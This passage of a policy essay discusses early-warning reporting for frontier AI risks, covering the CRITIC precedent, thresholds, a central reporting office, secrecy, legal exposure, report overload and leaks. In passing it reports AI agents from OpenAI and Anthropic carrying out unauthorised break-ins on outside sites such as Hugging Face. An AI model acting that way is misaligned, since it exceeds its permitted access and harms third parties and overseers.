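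The indicators also concern behaviour more than ability. A model that follows every instruction but has become far better at designing viruses would trigger none of them. Detecting a jump in ability would require a second list of capabilities, such as completing a simulated network attack that no earlier model could finish.

For urgent messages, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to alert the president and other top officials to grave threats. In its first year, it cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic.

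A similar line for AI would mainly shorten the reporting delay. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the public a day after recognising its own agents, but recognition had taken at least 55 days. A faster line would have helped little unless the people who saw the early signs had been allowed to use it before they were sure what the signs meant.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The abilities on the list should be well short of those that would force the project to pause. This low threshold would give leaders time to prepare, and sending a report would not be an admission that something had gone badly wrong.

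A centre could also help with recognition by comparing reports from different organisations. In 2026, RubyGems, a German wiki and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about OpenAI's agents, and outside researchers connected much of it only in September. An office that received all three sets of records might have seen the similarities by midsummer. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its emergency office is required to review only developers' reports.

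Finland and Norway have proposed an international version. Their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asks for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Its signatories come from 29 countries and the European Commission, and include Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. The main difficulty, as Bello points out, is that states can't act together on a threshold unless they have agreed on its definition and know that a model has crossed it. The institution would therefore need agreed tests and access to unreleased models, and the companies with the most advanced ones are mostly in the United States.

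### Secrecy, lawsuits, overload and leaks

Companies have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a full account of how a model designed a dangerous virus could help somebody make it, and details of a new training method could help a competitor. Both state laws allow for this by exempting incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests. A first warning can also leave out most of the sensitive material. An official needs to know what kind of ability the model has shown, how sure the company is, who has access to the model and what the company has done so far, none of which explains how to reproduce the result.

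Governments can be too secretive as well. If an intelligence agency runs the centre, it may classify warnings so highly that hospitals, banks and allied countries never receive them. The people who most need to repair their systems often have no security clearance.

Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a company that reports an incident creates evidence that a regulator or a victim's lawyer can use against it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, and both now reportedly face formal EU investigations. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to search their old logs. The penalties for silence are small by comparison. In California, the legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Lawmakers could encourage reporting by reducing penalties for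 companies that report promptly and raising them for companies that conceal incidents.

Low thresholds would also produce many reports about nothing serious. If ten developers each sent two reports a month and the centre could examine three a week, 84 of the 240 reports it received each year would go unread. CRITIC could give its messages priority because they were rare. An AI centre would need a similar urgent category, with the sender's reasons stated at the top of each message. It would also need staff who could interpret a model's test results without the company's help.

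Leaks become more likely as more people receive a warning, and a leak can prompt competitors to act. In September, a partly mistaken rumour about another company's mathematical results led OpenAI to set its newest model to work on the same problems that day. In the same way, a leaked warning about a rival's hacking ability could push a competitor to look for that ability in its own models before anyone had prepared defences. However, the public learned of Mythos Preview from files that Anthropic had left unsecured, so a warning can leak even if it is kept inside the company.
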